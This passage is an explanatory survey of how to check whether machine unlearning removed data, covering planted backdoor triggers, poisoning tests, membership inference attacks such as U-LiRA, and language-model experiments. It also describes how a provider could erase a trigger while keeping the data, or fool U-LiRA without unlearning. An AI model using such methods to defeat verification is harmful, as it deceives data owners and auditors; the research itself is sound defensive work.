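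A high success rate on the original model, which was trained on the forget set, is weak evidence that an attack can detect incomplete unlearning. The original is too easy a test, because nobody has tried to hide anything in it. Plain questions may be enough to get Hale's allergy out of the original and still fail on a model that the company has trained to talk nonsense about her.

It is better to test the attack on models that still have the data but suppress it. A tester can train a model to refuse questions about the forget set, or add a filter that blocks the answers, and see whether the attack still recovers them. She can be more certain that the data remains if she knows where it is stored, as Deeb and Roger did when they ran unlearning only on layers that didn't hold the birth years. Their attack succeeded in that test, so its failures elsewhere are more informative. The tester also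 needs to run the attack on models retrained without the data to estimate its false positive rate.

An estimate of an attack's power is uncertain when it is based on few models. If an attack detects the data in 19 out of 20 models that retain it, the best estimate of its power is 0.95, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to nearly 1. After a failed attack, the probability that the model retains the data is 21% if the power is 0.75, compared with 5% if it is 0.95.

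The estimate is also an average over the examples the tester used. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) observes that nearly all evaluations use a randomly chosen forget set, without considering how strongly the model memorized each example. An attack might detect almost every unusual record but almost no ordinary ones. In Hale's case, it could have high power for the allergy and almost none for the bakery, so an average over the two would be misleading for both.

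An attack's power also depends on access to the model. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) notes that a data owner has far less access than the provider. If the provider measures an attack's power with access to the parameters, Hale can't assume that a version using only the model's replies is as powerful.

The hardest problem is that an attack's power to detect remaining information may depend on the unlearning method. Deeb and Roger's attack recovered most of the birth years from a model unlearned with RMU, but far fewer after two other methods. Those methods may have removed more of the information, or left it in a form that this attack is bad at recovering. The attack's success on models that suppress data in a familiar way doesn't show which is true, because a new method might hide the data differently.

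Mayo reasonably dismisses the possibility that an evil demon rigs her scales only when she weighs something of unknown weight, but a similar problem is less far-fetched with unlearning. A provider that knows which attacks the verifier will run can tune its method until they fail, while the same attacks still work on the suppressed models that the verifier uses to check them. The provider doesn't have to be dishonest, since researchers routinely choose the version of a method that scores best on standard tests. A verifier can reduce the risk by keeping some attacks secret until the method is final and checking each attack on several kinds of suppression.

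### Is repeated failure good enough in practice?

People trust their money and their lives to systems that nobody has proved secure, such as AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Confidence in AES rests largely on more than 25 years of public study in which cryptographers have failed to find a practical attack. If skilled teams with full access to an unlearned model spend years trying and failing to recover Hale's allergy, using attacks that work on models known to retain the data, a stranger who can only chat with the model will very probably fail too. Real attackers also have limited time and money, and may give up long before they have tried every possible attack.

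Proofs also have limits. One of AES's rivals, a cipher called DFC, came with a claim of "provable security". The *Status Report on the First Round* from NIST, the US standards agency, explains that the proofs covered some forms of attack under a particular mathematical model, and that researchers then applied attacks from outside that model to reduced versions of the cipher. DFC's designers acknowledged that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability". Brucker (2016), in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, also questions treating proof as the ideal and testing as a necessary evil, through a thought experiment about choosing an aircraft. Few passengers would want to be on the first flight of a plane that engineers had proved safe but never tested.

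This is a good argument for relying on failed attacks to judge whether a particular kind of attacker can recover the content, but a much weaker one for concluding that the forget set has no influence on the model. An influence can be too faint for any practical attack to detect. The fact that Hale owns a bakery might have such an influence. If the company promised to remove it, years of failed attempts to extract her details don't show that the company kept its promise.

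The comparison with AES also makes the evidence for most unlearned models look stronger than it is. Cryptographers all attack the same public cipher, so each failure adds to the evidence that it is secure. Each deletion request produces a new model with a different forget set, and failed attacks on one model are only indirect evidence about the next. The tests on a new method may come from its inventors, in the weeks before they publish. Those tests are much weaker evidence than twenty-five years of failed attacks on AES by rivals who would become famous if they succeeded.

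If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it could limit the claim to outsiders with a fixed number of queries, and withdraw the model if someone found a better attack. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can keep a copy and attack it with methods invented years later.

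## How reliable are backdoors planted to check deletion?

A verifier rarely knows how often her attack would detect retained data. With a backdoor, she can measure this before she asks for deletion, because she plants the evidence herself and can try the trigger on the original model. Researchers have put a lot of trust in such checks. *DeepObliviate* (2021) tests its unlearning method by adding a small trigger pattern to 500 training images, or 1,000 for the largest dataset. The paper concludes that if the trigger then hardly works on the unlearned model, "it proves that our method has deleted the unlearned data with backdoor". Even if that is right about the marked images, most customers will care more about the data they didn't mark.

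### A private trigger and a threshold

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, turned the idea into a statistical test for customers who can only ask a model for predictions. Suppose Ruth Hale also uploads 120 photographs to a company that trains an image classifier on many customers' pictures. She would proceed as follows:

1. Before uploading, she picks four pixels and a target label at random. In half of her photographs, she sets those pixels to a fixed value and changes the label to the target.
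2. Once the company has trained the model, she sends it new photographs with the same four pixels set and counts how many receive the target label.
3. She asks the company to delete all her photographs.
4. She sends n more photographs with the trigger and counts the hits, meaning those that receive the target label. If the count reaches a threshold c, she concludes that the company kept her data.

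The test depends on how likely the model is to give the target label to each photograph with the trigger. This probability is p if the company has kept Hale's data and q if it has deleted the data. Even after deletion, a classifier with ten labels will sometimes assign the target label, so q is above zero. Hale estimates p in step 2. She can estimate q by trying her trigger on the model before she uploads anything, or by trying a different random trigger that the model has never seen.

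If the queries are independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k hits is C(n, k) rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where r is either q or p and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n queries are hits. Adding up the right terms gives the two error rates:

- false positive rate = the sum of C(n, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all k from c to n;
- false negative rate = the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all k from 0 to c − 1.

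Sommer and colleagues illustrate the test with n = 5, q = 0.1 and p = 0.8. Two hits can fall among five queries in ten ways, and when p is 0.8 each way has probability 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.00512, so the probability of exactly two hits is 5.12%. The last column of the table adds a case in which the company has kept the data but something has weakened the trigger to p = 0.3.

| Hits out of five | Data deleted (q = 0.1) | Data kept (p = 0.8) | Data kept, trigger weakened (p = 0.3) |
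|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0.03% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 32.8% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 5.1% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 20.5% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 41.0% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 32.8% | 0.2% |

Five queries are enough for a good test. If Hale accuses the company whenever she sees three or more hits, she will wrongly accuse it about 0.9% of the time if it deleted her data, and fail to catch it about 5.8% of the time if it kept her data.

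With the weakened trigger, she will miss the retained data about 84% of the time. Two hits or fewer would then be hardly any evidence of deletion, but she cannot tell from the result that the trigger has weakened.

More queries help if the trigger still works a little. With 30 queries and a threshold of ten hits, she would miss the weakened trigger about 59% of the time, while about 150 queries would bring both error rates below 0.1%. But she would have no reason to send 150 if she believed that the trigger still worked 80% of the time. If its success rate has fallen to 10%, the same as for deleted data, she can't detect that the company kept her photographs, however many queries she sends.

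### How the test performed

Sommer and colleagues tried the test on four image datasets and a collection of news articles. In the main experiments, 5% of users planted triggers, each of these users altered half of her data, and each test used 30 queries. For the articles, the trigger was four words chosen by the user, which replaced four of the last fifteen words. With the false positive rate capped at 0.001, the average false negative rate was far below 0.001 on every dataset.

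| Dataset | q | p | p after a backdoor defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 10.98% | 95.60% | 66.61% |
| FEMNIST (digits grouped by writer) | 8.48% | 99.98% | 71.03% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 7.75% | 95.67% | 75.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.08% | 93.87% | 85.16% |
| AG News (articles, 4 topics) | 26.49% | 95.64% | Not applicable |

On CIFAR-10, these settings mean accusing the provider after nine or more hits out of 30. A model that kept the data would score eight or fewer with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The triggers lowered accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures only slightly, from 91.03% to 90.54%.

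The last column shows the results when the provider kept the data but tried to remove the triggers with a defence called Neural Cleanse. This defence searches for small patterns that push pictures towards a particular label, then trains the model to give the correct labels when those patterns are present. It weakened every trigger, but not enough to defeat the test. The highest false negative rate was about 0.005%, on EMNIST.

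These tiny error rates are based on the average values of p and q, and individual users' rates can be much higher. About 3.8% of users testing alone on CIFAR-10, and about 8.1% on AG News, couldn't get their false negative rate below 0.001. When three users pooled their results, that share fell below 0.001% on the image datasets and to 0.04% on AG News. For someone like Hale, the chance of having an unreliable trigger therefore matters much more than the 4 × 10⁻²⁴ error rate.

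Some users' triggers worked well even though their data had never been in the training set. Sommer and colleagues think other users had chosen similar triggers with the same target label. If another customer's trigger clashed with Hale's in this way, she could accuse an honest company of keeping her data. She might notice the clash if she tested her trigger before uploading her data, provided the model had already been trained on the other customer's photographs. If she tested a different random trigger instead, she would learn only how often triggers work by accident in general, and could easily miss a clash with her own.

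Hale must also be able to alter her data before the company gets it. She needs at least a few tens of examples, so she couldn't use the test for the single customer file that mentions her allergy. Zhou, Fu and Dai (2024) add in *TruVRF* that nobody can plant a trigger in data that is already public, so many people who might want to check a deletion can't use the test. They propose instead measuring how the model's gradients change after unlearning.

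Sommer and colleagues also assume that the provider cannot tell who is asking. Otherwise it could train a separate model for each customer without her data and use it only to answer her queries. They suggest that customers send their queries through an anonymous network such as Tor. Customers should also test soon after the deletion, because a provider that keeps training its model on new data may overwrite the trigger without deleting anything.

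### When the trigger goes and the data stays

The binomial calculation compares only two possibilities. Either the company excluded all of Hale's data from the model, or it kept the data and the trigger still works with probability p. The calculation leaves out a third, in which the company edits the model until the trigger stops working but her other photographs still influence it. Hale measured p on the original model, so the calculation gives the test's power only against a company that ignores her request.

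The experiments don't fill this gap. Ideally, Sommer and colleagues would have retrained the model without each user in turn. To save computing power, they left 20% of the users out of training on every dataset except ImageNet, where they tried new triggers on the trained model. So q measures how a trigger behaves on a model that never learned it. This is the right comparison if a provider retrains without any of Hale's photographs, because the marked and unmarked ones are both gone from the training data. But an approximate method edits a model that has already learned both, and may remove the effects of one group more thoroughly than the other.

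In *SMS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied an approximate unlearning method to a classifier of handwritten digits. Accuracy on the examples with the backdoor fell quickly, while accuracy on the user's genuine examples fell much more slowly. Someone who checked only the trigger could have declared the unlearning complete too early. One plausible reason is that the trigger links a few pixels to a wrong label, and a small edit to the model can break that link, whereas the genuine examples support what the model has learned from everyone else's digits. A model retrained without the genuine examples would therefore still classify most of them correctly, so the slower fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show how much of their influence remained.

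Research on repairing models trained on tampered data provides clearer evidence. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments with Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest of the data. The method removed a backdoor's effect even when the forget set contained only 10% of the altered examples. If Hale had planted that backdoor, a company could have passed her test after processing only a small part of her request.

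Someone repairing a damaged model wants to remove a trigger even when only some of the altered data is known. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) addresses this problem and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% with Selective Synaptic Dampening to 1.41%. Schoepf and Foster point out that this goal differs from unlearning for privacy, where the provider knows all the data it has to remove. If a method is good at removing triggers from partial information, the loss of a trigger is poor evidence of what happened to the rest of the data.

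*Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports almost the opposite result for retraining, which failed to remove the harmful effects even when 80% of the altered examples had been identified. A trigger can therefore also survive when a provider has removed most of the data it was planted in. This helps to catch a provider that deletes only part of what a customer asked for, but the trigger's success rate doesn't measure how much data is left.

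A trigger can also raise a false alarm when a customer asks for only some of her data to be deleted. Wang and colleagues tested a backdoor check called MIB on requests to delete several unmarked examples, with the marked ones left in the training data. Even after full retraining, the check reported that the data was present 100% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The model still contained the trigger because nobody had asked to delete the marked examples. If Hale wants to withdraw ten unmarked photographs and leave the others, she can't use a trigger in the others to check whether the company complied.

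### Tying the marker to the data

One response is to put a marker in every example the customer may want to withdraw. Wang and colleagues do this with a "seed", such as a small digit in the corner of a photograph. The label stays the same, so the marked photograph is still a genuine training example. But an ordinary classifier is unlikely to learn the seed, because it doesn't help predict the label.

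The provider therefore trains the model simultaneously to classify each photograph and to reconstruct it, including the seed. The two tasks share most of the model's parameters. The customer separately trains a small classifier to recognise her seed. After the deletion, she sends the model a marked photograph and checks whether the seed still appears in the reconstruction.

Before unlearning, this check found the seed in 97.67% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 95.38% on CelebA, a set of face photographs. After retraining without the marked examples, the figures fell to 0% and 2.05%. The seed also disappeared after unlearning with the approximate method that Wang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. When they made the seed almost invisible, the check found it only 65.67% of the time even before unlearning, so a customer who hides her marker well may get a much weaker test.

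Wang and colleagues go further and argue that once the seed is gone, any information the model had about that example's label must be gone too. Their proof uses the claim that the model's internal representation z shares much less information with the label y than with the marked photograph xₛ, or I(z; y) ≪ I(z; xₛ). This is plausible, since a choice among ten labels carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a photograph carries far more. But the inequality compares only total amounts of information. The seed is a small part of the photograph, so the model could lose it while keeping the rest, including whatever helped it learn the label.

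They acknowledge something close to this, citing work in which a dishonest provider erases a backdoor or seed but leaves the rest of a user's example intact. Their scheme also needs far more cooperation from the provider than a backdoor does, because the provider has to train the reconstruction task and let customers see its output. They put the extra computation at roughly 10–20%. In their timings, training took 11–24% longer than with the backdoor check and about 40% longer than with no check.

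Xue and colleagues describe DuplexGuard, which pairs the forget set with a second group of examples that contain a hidden backdoor. The backdoor stays inactive while the forget set is in the model and activates when the forget set is removed. The customer therefore takes an active backdoor as a sign of deletion.

This addresses an important weakness of the ordinary test, in which Hale may wrongly conclude that the company deleted her data if a defence or later training weakens her original trigger. If the same thing happens to a DuplexGuard backdoor, it never becomes active, so she is more likely to accuse an honest company than to trust a dishonest one. But an edit that only stops the forget set from suppressing the backdoor could still activate it while leaving other traces of the data. Honest deletion also leaves a working backdoor in the company's model, which many companies would reasonably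 refuse to accept.

IndirectVerify, a scheme Xue and colleagues also describe, avoids a visible trigger in the test picture. The customer slightly changes one example so that training on it alters how the model classifies another. If unlearning removes the changed example's influence, the model's classification of the other example should change. For language models, WaterDrum watermarks the training text with a secret key that only the owner has. Models trained on the text produce a signal that the owner can detect with her key, and she checks whether it disappears after unlearning. Both schemes still use a planted effect to infer whether the data's influence is gone, and an approximate method could in principle remove that effect more thoroughly than the rest of the influence.

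### Planted examples as a test of unlearning methods

The difference between the marker and the data it marks matters most when the marker disappears. If the marker stays, and a retrained model wouldn't show it, the method didn't fully unlearn at least the marked examples. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods this way in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They altered part of the training data, trained a model, gave the unlearning method every altered example as the forget set, and measured whether the planted effect remained. Each method could use up to 10% of the computing power of the original training.

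The experiments used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Some alterations made the model misclassify chosen pictures or reviews that contained a chosen word, while others lowered its overall accuracy. None of the eight unlearning methods consistently matched retraining.

The table gives their results for the alterations that lower accuracy in general, with 1,250 altered CIFAR-10 images and ten passes of further training.

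| Model | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| Original, trained on the altered images | 69.62% |
| Retrained without them | 89.24% |
| Further training on the retain set | 86.69% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model to disagree with the original on the forget set | 84.15% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.80% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.26% |
| Training in reverse on the forget set | 10% |

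Further training on the retain set recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the same method usually failed to remove the alterations aimed at particular pictures, even though the model's general accuracy remained good. A tester who had planted only the first kind of alteration would have rated the method much higher.

In the bottom rows, training in reverse reduced accuracy to 10%, which is what random guessing would give with ten classes. The method certainly failed, but it damaged the model so much that the low accuracy can't show whether the altered images still had any influence.

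Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a test that avoids this problem. They add random noise to some training images, too faint to see, and keep a record of it. For each altered image they later compute

score = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖),

where ξ is the noise added to the image and ε is its standard deviation. The gradient g, computed on the clean version of the image, gives the direction in which changing the pixels would most increase the model's error. The score measures how closely the noise lines up with that direction.

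If the noise did not influence the model, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the tester knows the false positive rate without training a reference model, just as an author does when she hides a random string in a document. If the noise did influence the model, the mean rises above 0. A single score is weak evidence, but the researchers altered 750 images, and the average of 750 independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√750, or about 0.037. An average of 0.15 would be about four standard deviations above 0.

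Most of the methods looked successful under a standard membership inference attack, but on the image classifier the noise test showed that none had fully removed the altered images' influence. The noise test's main drawback for someone like Hale is that it uses the model's gradients, which a company that offers only predictions won't give her.

Planted examples may be unusually hard to unlearn. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest this is because such examples move a model's parameters farther than ordinary examples do, and in a direction that more training on clean data barely affects. Experiments with simpler models supported both explanations. A method that fails on planted examples might therefore do better on Hale's ordinary photographs, but its inventor could no longer claim that it works for every forget set.

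Wang and colleagues found the reverse: the backdoor disappeared faster than the genuine data. Both results can be right, because they come from different unlearning methods and different alterations. *MUBox* (2025), which compares unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 with up to 5,000 altered images, also reports that the methods' success varies a lot with the type of alteration and the conditions of the attack. Markers are not consistently easier or harder to remove than the data around them. To draw conclusions about unmarked data, a verifier would have to measure the difference for the particular method and marker, by comparing the results for marked and unmarked data with those from a retrained model.

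## How much does a failed membership inference attack show?

A membership inference attack needs no planted marker, so Ruth Hale could use one to check any of her photographs. But the usual contrast between training examples and unseen ones doesn't fit an unlearned example, because the model learned it and the provider then tried to remove it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, therefore define the attack as a different game:

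1. A challenger trains a model, chooses a forget set and runs the unlearning method.
2. She flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, she picks an example from the forget set, and if it lands tails, she picks one that the model never saw.
3. The attacker receives the example and the unlearned model, and guesses how the coin landed. He may know the training algorithm, the unlearning algorithm and what the data is generally like.

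An attacker who guesses at random is right half the time. If the unlearning method produced each possible model with exactly the same probability as retraining, even the best attacker could do no better. But when a mediocre attacker is right only half the time, a better one might still be right more often. Hayes and colleagues argue that most attacks in the unlearning literature are far from optimal, and that their failure is therefore weak evidence that the unlearning worked.

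Hale already knows that the company trained on her photographs. The membership inference game matters to her because a stranger who can win it can find out that the company once had her data. That would break a promise to leave no evidence of the training, but it wouldn't show that the stranger could recover the photographs.

### A separate rule for each example

Hayes and colleagues use the term "population attack" for an attack that applies one rule to every example. In a common version, the attacker records the unlearned model's errors on half of the forget set and on an equal number of unseen examples. The attacker then trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on the other half of the forget set and more unseen examples.

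Using the same confidence threshold for every example works badly when some examples are much easier than others. Suppose a model that had trained on neither photograph would correctly label an ordinary photograph of a cat with 95% confidence, but Hale's photograph of an oddly shaped loaf with only 20%. The model then trains on the loaf but not the cat, and after unlearning, its confidence on the loaf is 60%. An attack that treats anything above 80% as former training data would wrongly flag the cat and miss the loaf. An attacker who knew how models usually respond to the loaf without training on it would find 60% suspicious.

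U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues adapted from an earlier attack called LiRA, estimates what is usual for each example:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on data that includes the example, applies the unlearning method to remove it, and records each model's confidence p in the correct label.
2. He records the same confidence for shadow models that never trained on the example.
3. He converts each confidence to φ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
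4. He fits a normal distribution to each group, with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² for the models that unlearned the example, and μ₀ and σ₀² for those that never saw it.
5. He computes the same quantity, o, for the model under attack and compares how likely it is under the two distributions.

Writing N(o; μ, σ²) for the height of a normal curve at o, the estimated probability that the model unlearned the example is

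N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) / [N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(o; μ₀, σ₀²)].

The attacker guesses "unlearned" if this probability exceeds one half. For the loaf, suppose μ₁ is 0.4, μ₀ is −1.4 and both variances are 1. If the model under attack has 50% confidence, then o is 0. At that point the first curve is about 2.5 times as high as the second, so the probability is about 71%.

U-LiRA compares likelihoods because Neyman and Pearson proved that, among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one based on the ratio of the two true likelihoods has the greatest power. But U-LiRA only approximates that test. It reduces the whole model to one number and replaces the true distributions with normal curves fitted to a limited number of shadow models, so a failed U-LiRA attack doesn't prove that the model has unlearned its data.

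### How much the common attack missed

Hayes and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10. They trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures. For each classifier, they ran every unlearning method on 40 forget sets of 200 pictures, all from the same class. This produced 10,240 unlearned models per method, half of them shadow models and half targets. For each picture, U-LiRA used 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it.

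Before any unlearning, both attacks were right just over 78% of the time. The two best unlearning methods were SCRUB and SPARSITY. SPARSITY trains the model further on the retain set while pushing its parameters towards zero. After these methods, the common attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times the common attack's, so if the common attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%.

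The common attack did worse than U-LiRA even though it had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of the target model's own behaviour, while U-LiRA had to learn from other models. Someone who relied on the common attack would have been right that SCRUB and SPARSITY reduced the leak, but would have greatly underestimated how much remained.

The gap was wider on PaLM 2, a Google language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 general prompts and responses, plus 300 examples of their own: 100 random strings, 100 questions and answers containing private information, such as a named person's salary, and 100 false or hostile answers. They then tried to unlearn one group at a time, by reversing training on the forget set or by continuing to train on other data. U-LiRA's accuracy fell below 80% only on the random strings, although unlearning looked much more successful when measured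 with the common attack.

The PaLM 2 experiment has a weakness, however. The comparison models had never seen any of the 300 added examples, while each unlearned model had unlearned 100 and kept the other 200. A properly retrained model would also have kept those 200, so their absence from the comparison models could account for some of the difference U-LiRA detected. The experiment also used only ten shadow models of each kind. The CIFAR-10 result is smaller but more convincing.

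### The people behind an average

An attack can have an accuracy of only 55% and still seriously expose a few people. Suppose an attacker can identify 20 of 200 customers with certainty and has to guess about the rest. He will be right about those 20 and, on average, 90 of the other 180, which is 55% overall. He would get the same score if he had a slight advantage on all 200.

Grimes, Abidi and colleagues point out in *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2024) that people without a guarantee care mainly about the worst outcome for themselves, yet studies of unlearning almost always report averages. It is more informative to fix the false positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.1%, and count how many members of the forget set the attack still identifies, which would reveal the 20 exposed customers.

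When Hayes and colleagues looked at individual pictures, they found that every unlearning method they tested made some of the forget set easier to identify than before. The methods are designed to work well on average, but models unlearn different examples at different speeds. For example, SCRUB stops when average accuracy on the forget set is close to that on similar unseen pictures. By then it may have changed the model too little for some pictures and too much for others.

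Too much unlearning makes an example easy to detect again. Two passes of one method brought PaLM 2's errors on the random strings close to those of models never trained on them, and U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply. Further passes pushed the errors well above that level, and by the tenth pass the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning. An attacker who looked only for unusually low errors would have missed the strings, because their errors were now unusually high.

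Hayes and colleagues tried to keep unlearning from making the model worse at predicting the strings than a model that had never seen them. They dropped each string from the unlearning once the model predicted it no better than the other model did. But the predictions for many dropped strings kept getting worse, probably because the model was learning to treat any random string as unlikely. When the researchers stopped the unlearning, the U-LiRA attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

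An attack can also fail by chance. In one experiment, 100 models learned and then unlearned the same CIFAR-10 picture, differing only in the order of their training data. U-LiRA gave an average probability above 0.9 that the models had unlearned the picture, but it guessed wrong on ten of them. A verifier who tested only one model, and happened to pick one of those ten, would have thought the picture was safe, even though the unlearning method leaves it exposed nine times out of ten.

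Unlearning can also expose customers who never asked for their data to be removed. After SCRUB or SPARSITY, U-LiRA identified more than half of the retained examples more confidently than before. The share was nearly 70% for a method that reverses training on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. This is probably because these methods train further on the retain set, so the model fits it more closely. A test on the forget set will not detect whether Hale's request has made a neighbour's photographs easier to identify.

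### Choosing what to compare

The meaning of a failed membership attack depends partly on what the attack compares unlearned examples with. RULI, the attack in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, makes two comparisons for each example, both starting with shadow models that learned the example and then unlearned it. To measure privacy, RULI compares these models with ones that never saw the example but have unlearned other data. To measure how well the unlearning method imitates retraining, it compares them with models that never saw the example and have not gone through any unlearning.

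The two attacks can disagree. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's confidence from 80% to 60% on all photographs of bread, including those it never saw. Hale's loaf doesn't stand out from other bread, so the privacy attack fails. But a retrained model would have 80% confidence, so the attack that tries to tell the two models apart succeeds. The privacy result is good news for Hale, but it doesn't show that the company's model matches a retrained one. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Hayes and colleagues made the first kind of comparison and their PaLM 2 experiment was closer to the second, which is another reason not to compare their figures directly.

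An unsuitable set of unseen examples can also mislead a tester. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 documents and retrained them without 200 of those. They used AUC to measure how well an attack separated the 200 documents from unseen ones. AUC is 0.5 when the attack cannot separate the groups and close to 0 or 1 when it separates them well. The retrained models were not fine-tuned on the 200 documents, so a fair comparison should give about 0.5.

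With documents from a benchmark called ArxivMIA, the retrained models scored within the range of 0.45 to 0.55 that the researchers had set in advance. With BookMIA, a similar benchmark of books, one retrained model scored 0.122, so a tester would have concluded that even exact retraining had failed. BookMIA classifies texts by whether a model probably saw them in pretraining, not by whether it saw them in fine-tuning. For one model, Gulati and Wunder replaced the unseen texts with unused ones from the same pool as the forget set, and the score for exact retraining moved from 0.257 to 0.523, back within the range.

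A model that has unlearned nothing could also score 0.5 if the unseen texts differ from the forget set in a way that cancels out the effect of training. A badly damaged model can score 0.5 too, because it does poorly on everything. Gulati and Wunder therefore required an unlearned model to pass three tests: an AUC near 0.5, errors on the forget set that had moved at least halfway towards the retrained model's with little change on the retain set, and little loss of general quality. They tested this fully on only one benchmark and model, where no version of three approximate methods passed all three tests. Some models would have passed on AUC alone despite severe damage.

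Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, raise the more general objection that ordinary membership attacks learn to separate training examples from unseen ones, but testers then apply them to unlearned examples, which may resemble neither. The paper proves an upper limit on the attack's error that rises as unlearned examples become less like the ones the attack learned from. The error could therefore be large, but the proof doesn't show that it is large in any particular case, because the limit can rise while the error stays the same.

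Their alternative, SMI, needs no shadow models. It examines the model's internal representations and treats their distribution on the forget set, F_u, as a mixture:

F_u ≈ (1 − ρ)F_m + ρF_n,

where F_m is the distribution for examples still in the training data and F_n the distribution for unseen ones. If ρ is 1, the forget set looks like unseen data. But an example that a model has unlearned too strongly may look like neither group, so no mixture describes it well, and SMI still returns a value between 0 and 1. Its method of estimating uncertainty, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the forget set, doesn't test whether the mixture is a good description in the first place.

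### When the attacker remembers the old model

So far the attacker could query only the unlearned model. A competitor of Hale's who saved the old model's predictions could compare them with the new ones. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) argues that earlier studies overlooked this advantage.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, built an attack for this situation. The attacker trains a shadow model, unlearns some of its data, and records its confidence in the correct label before and after unlearning. The attacker then trains a small classifier on these pairs to sort examples into forgotten, retained and unseen. This attack applies the same rule to every example, but uses more information than the common attack.

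The table gives the attack's F1 score on the forget set. F1 combines the share of forgotten examples the attack finds with how often it is right when it calls an example forgotten. All the models are ResNet-18 classifiers.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA (exact) | 85.5% | 63.7% | 96.5% |
| Full retraining (exact) | 79.7% | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| SPARSITY | 76.7% | 59.5% | 90.2% |
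| SCRUB | 70.7% | 49.3% | 85.9% |
| Training in reverse on the forget set | 67.8% | 51.9% | 78.3% |

The attack generally works best after exact unlearning. Fu and colleagues explain that approximate methods leave some of the forget set's influence behind, so the model's confidence on some forgotten examples changes no more than on retained ones. A failed attack therefore does not show that the model has unlearned the data. If the company ignored Hale's request, the predictions before and after would be identical, and the attack could not tell her photographs from retained ones. A successful attack is no evidence that the unlearning was insufficient, though it does mean that someone with the old predictions could discover that Hale asked for deletion.

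Hiding the confidence scores weakens this attack too. In another experiment with full retraining, Fu and colleagues gave the attacker only the predicted labels, and the attack's overall F1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.9% to 53.3%.

They also report that retained data became more exposed, even after full retraining. An older attack correctly identified 80.3% of retained CIFAR-10 pictures as training data before unlearning and 90.9% afterwards, or 92.9% according to a second table in the paper. But without the matching figures for unseen pictures, it's hard to know how much of the rise comes from the attack becoming more likely to label any picture as training data.

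### When only a weak attack is affordable

U-LiRA's main disadvantage is the amount of computation it requires. Grimes and colleagues calculate that an earlier adaptation of LiRA to unlearning required more than 2.5 million runs of each unlearning method. Hayes and colleagues used 10,240 on CIFAR-10. They could attack PaLM 2 only because they were removing material from a small fine-tuning dataset, so every shadow model could start from the same pretrained model. An attacker testing the removal of something a language model learned in pretraining would have to repeat the pretraining for each shadow model. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, so even twenty shadow models of that size would cost more than $2 billion.

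In their experiments, the common attack and U-LiRA ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a tester may be able to find the better of two methods without shadow models. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this finding to justify using simple attacks, since it tests only whether an addition improves an existing method.

That is a reasonable use, provided nobody has tuned the methods until the simple attack fails. Grimes and colleagues did something close to such tuning in preliminary experiments. They chose each method's settings over 100 trials, partly to bring a simple attack's accuracy as close as possible to 50%. They also found that methods that defeat the simple attack don't necessarily defeat stronger ones. And Hale can't learn from a ranking, even an accurate one, whether the best method protects her well enough.

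Grimes and colleagues recommend offline LiRA as a compromise. It requires only one unlearning run, and the attacker can test more examples without training new shadow models. The researchers describe it as weaker than the full attack but much stronger than logistic regression.

More computing power doesn't guarantee a good attack, because U-LiRA can fail when its normal curves fit the data badly. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the values from unlearned models formed two humps, while those from models that had never seen the example formed one. Both groups had almost the same mean and variance, so the fitted curves were nearly identical and U-LiRA was right only about 58% of the time. When they estimated the shapes without assuming normality, accuracy rose to nearly 80%. For a real CIFAR-10 picture, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. They add that anyone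 can easily make a model produce the two humps without retraining it, so a dishonest provider who expected U-LiRA could try to defeat it without unlearning anything.

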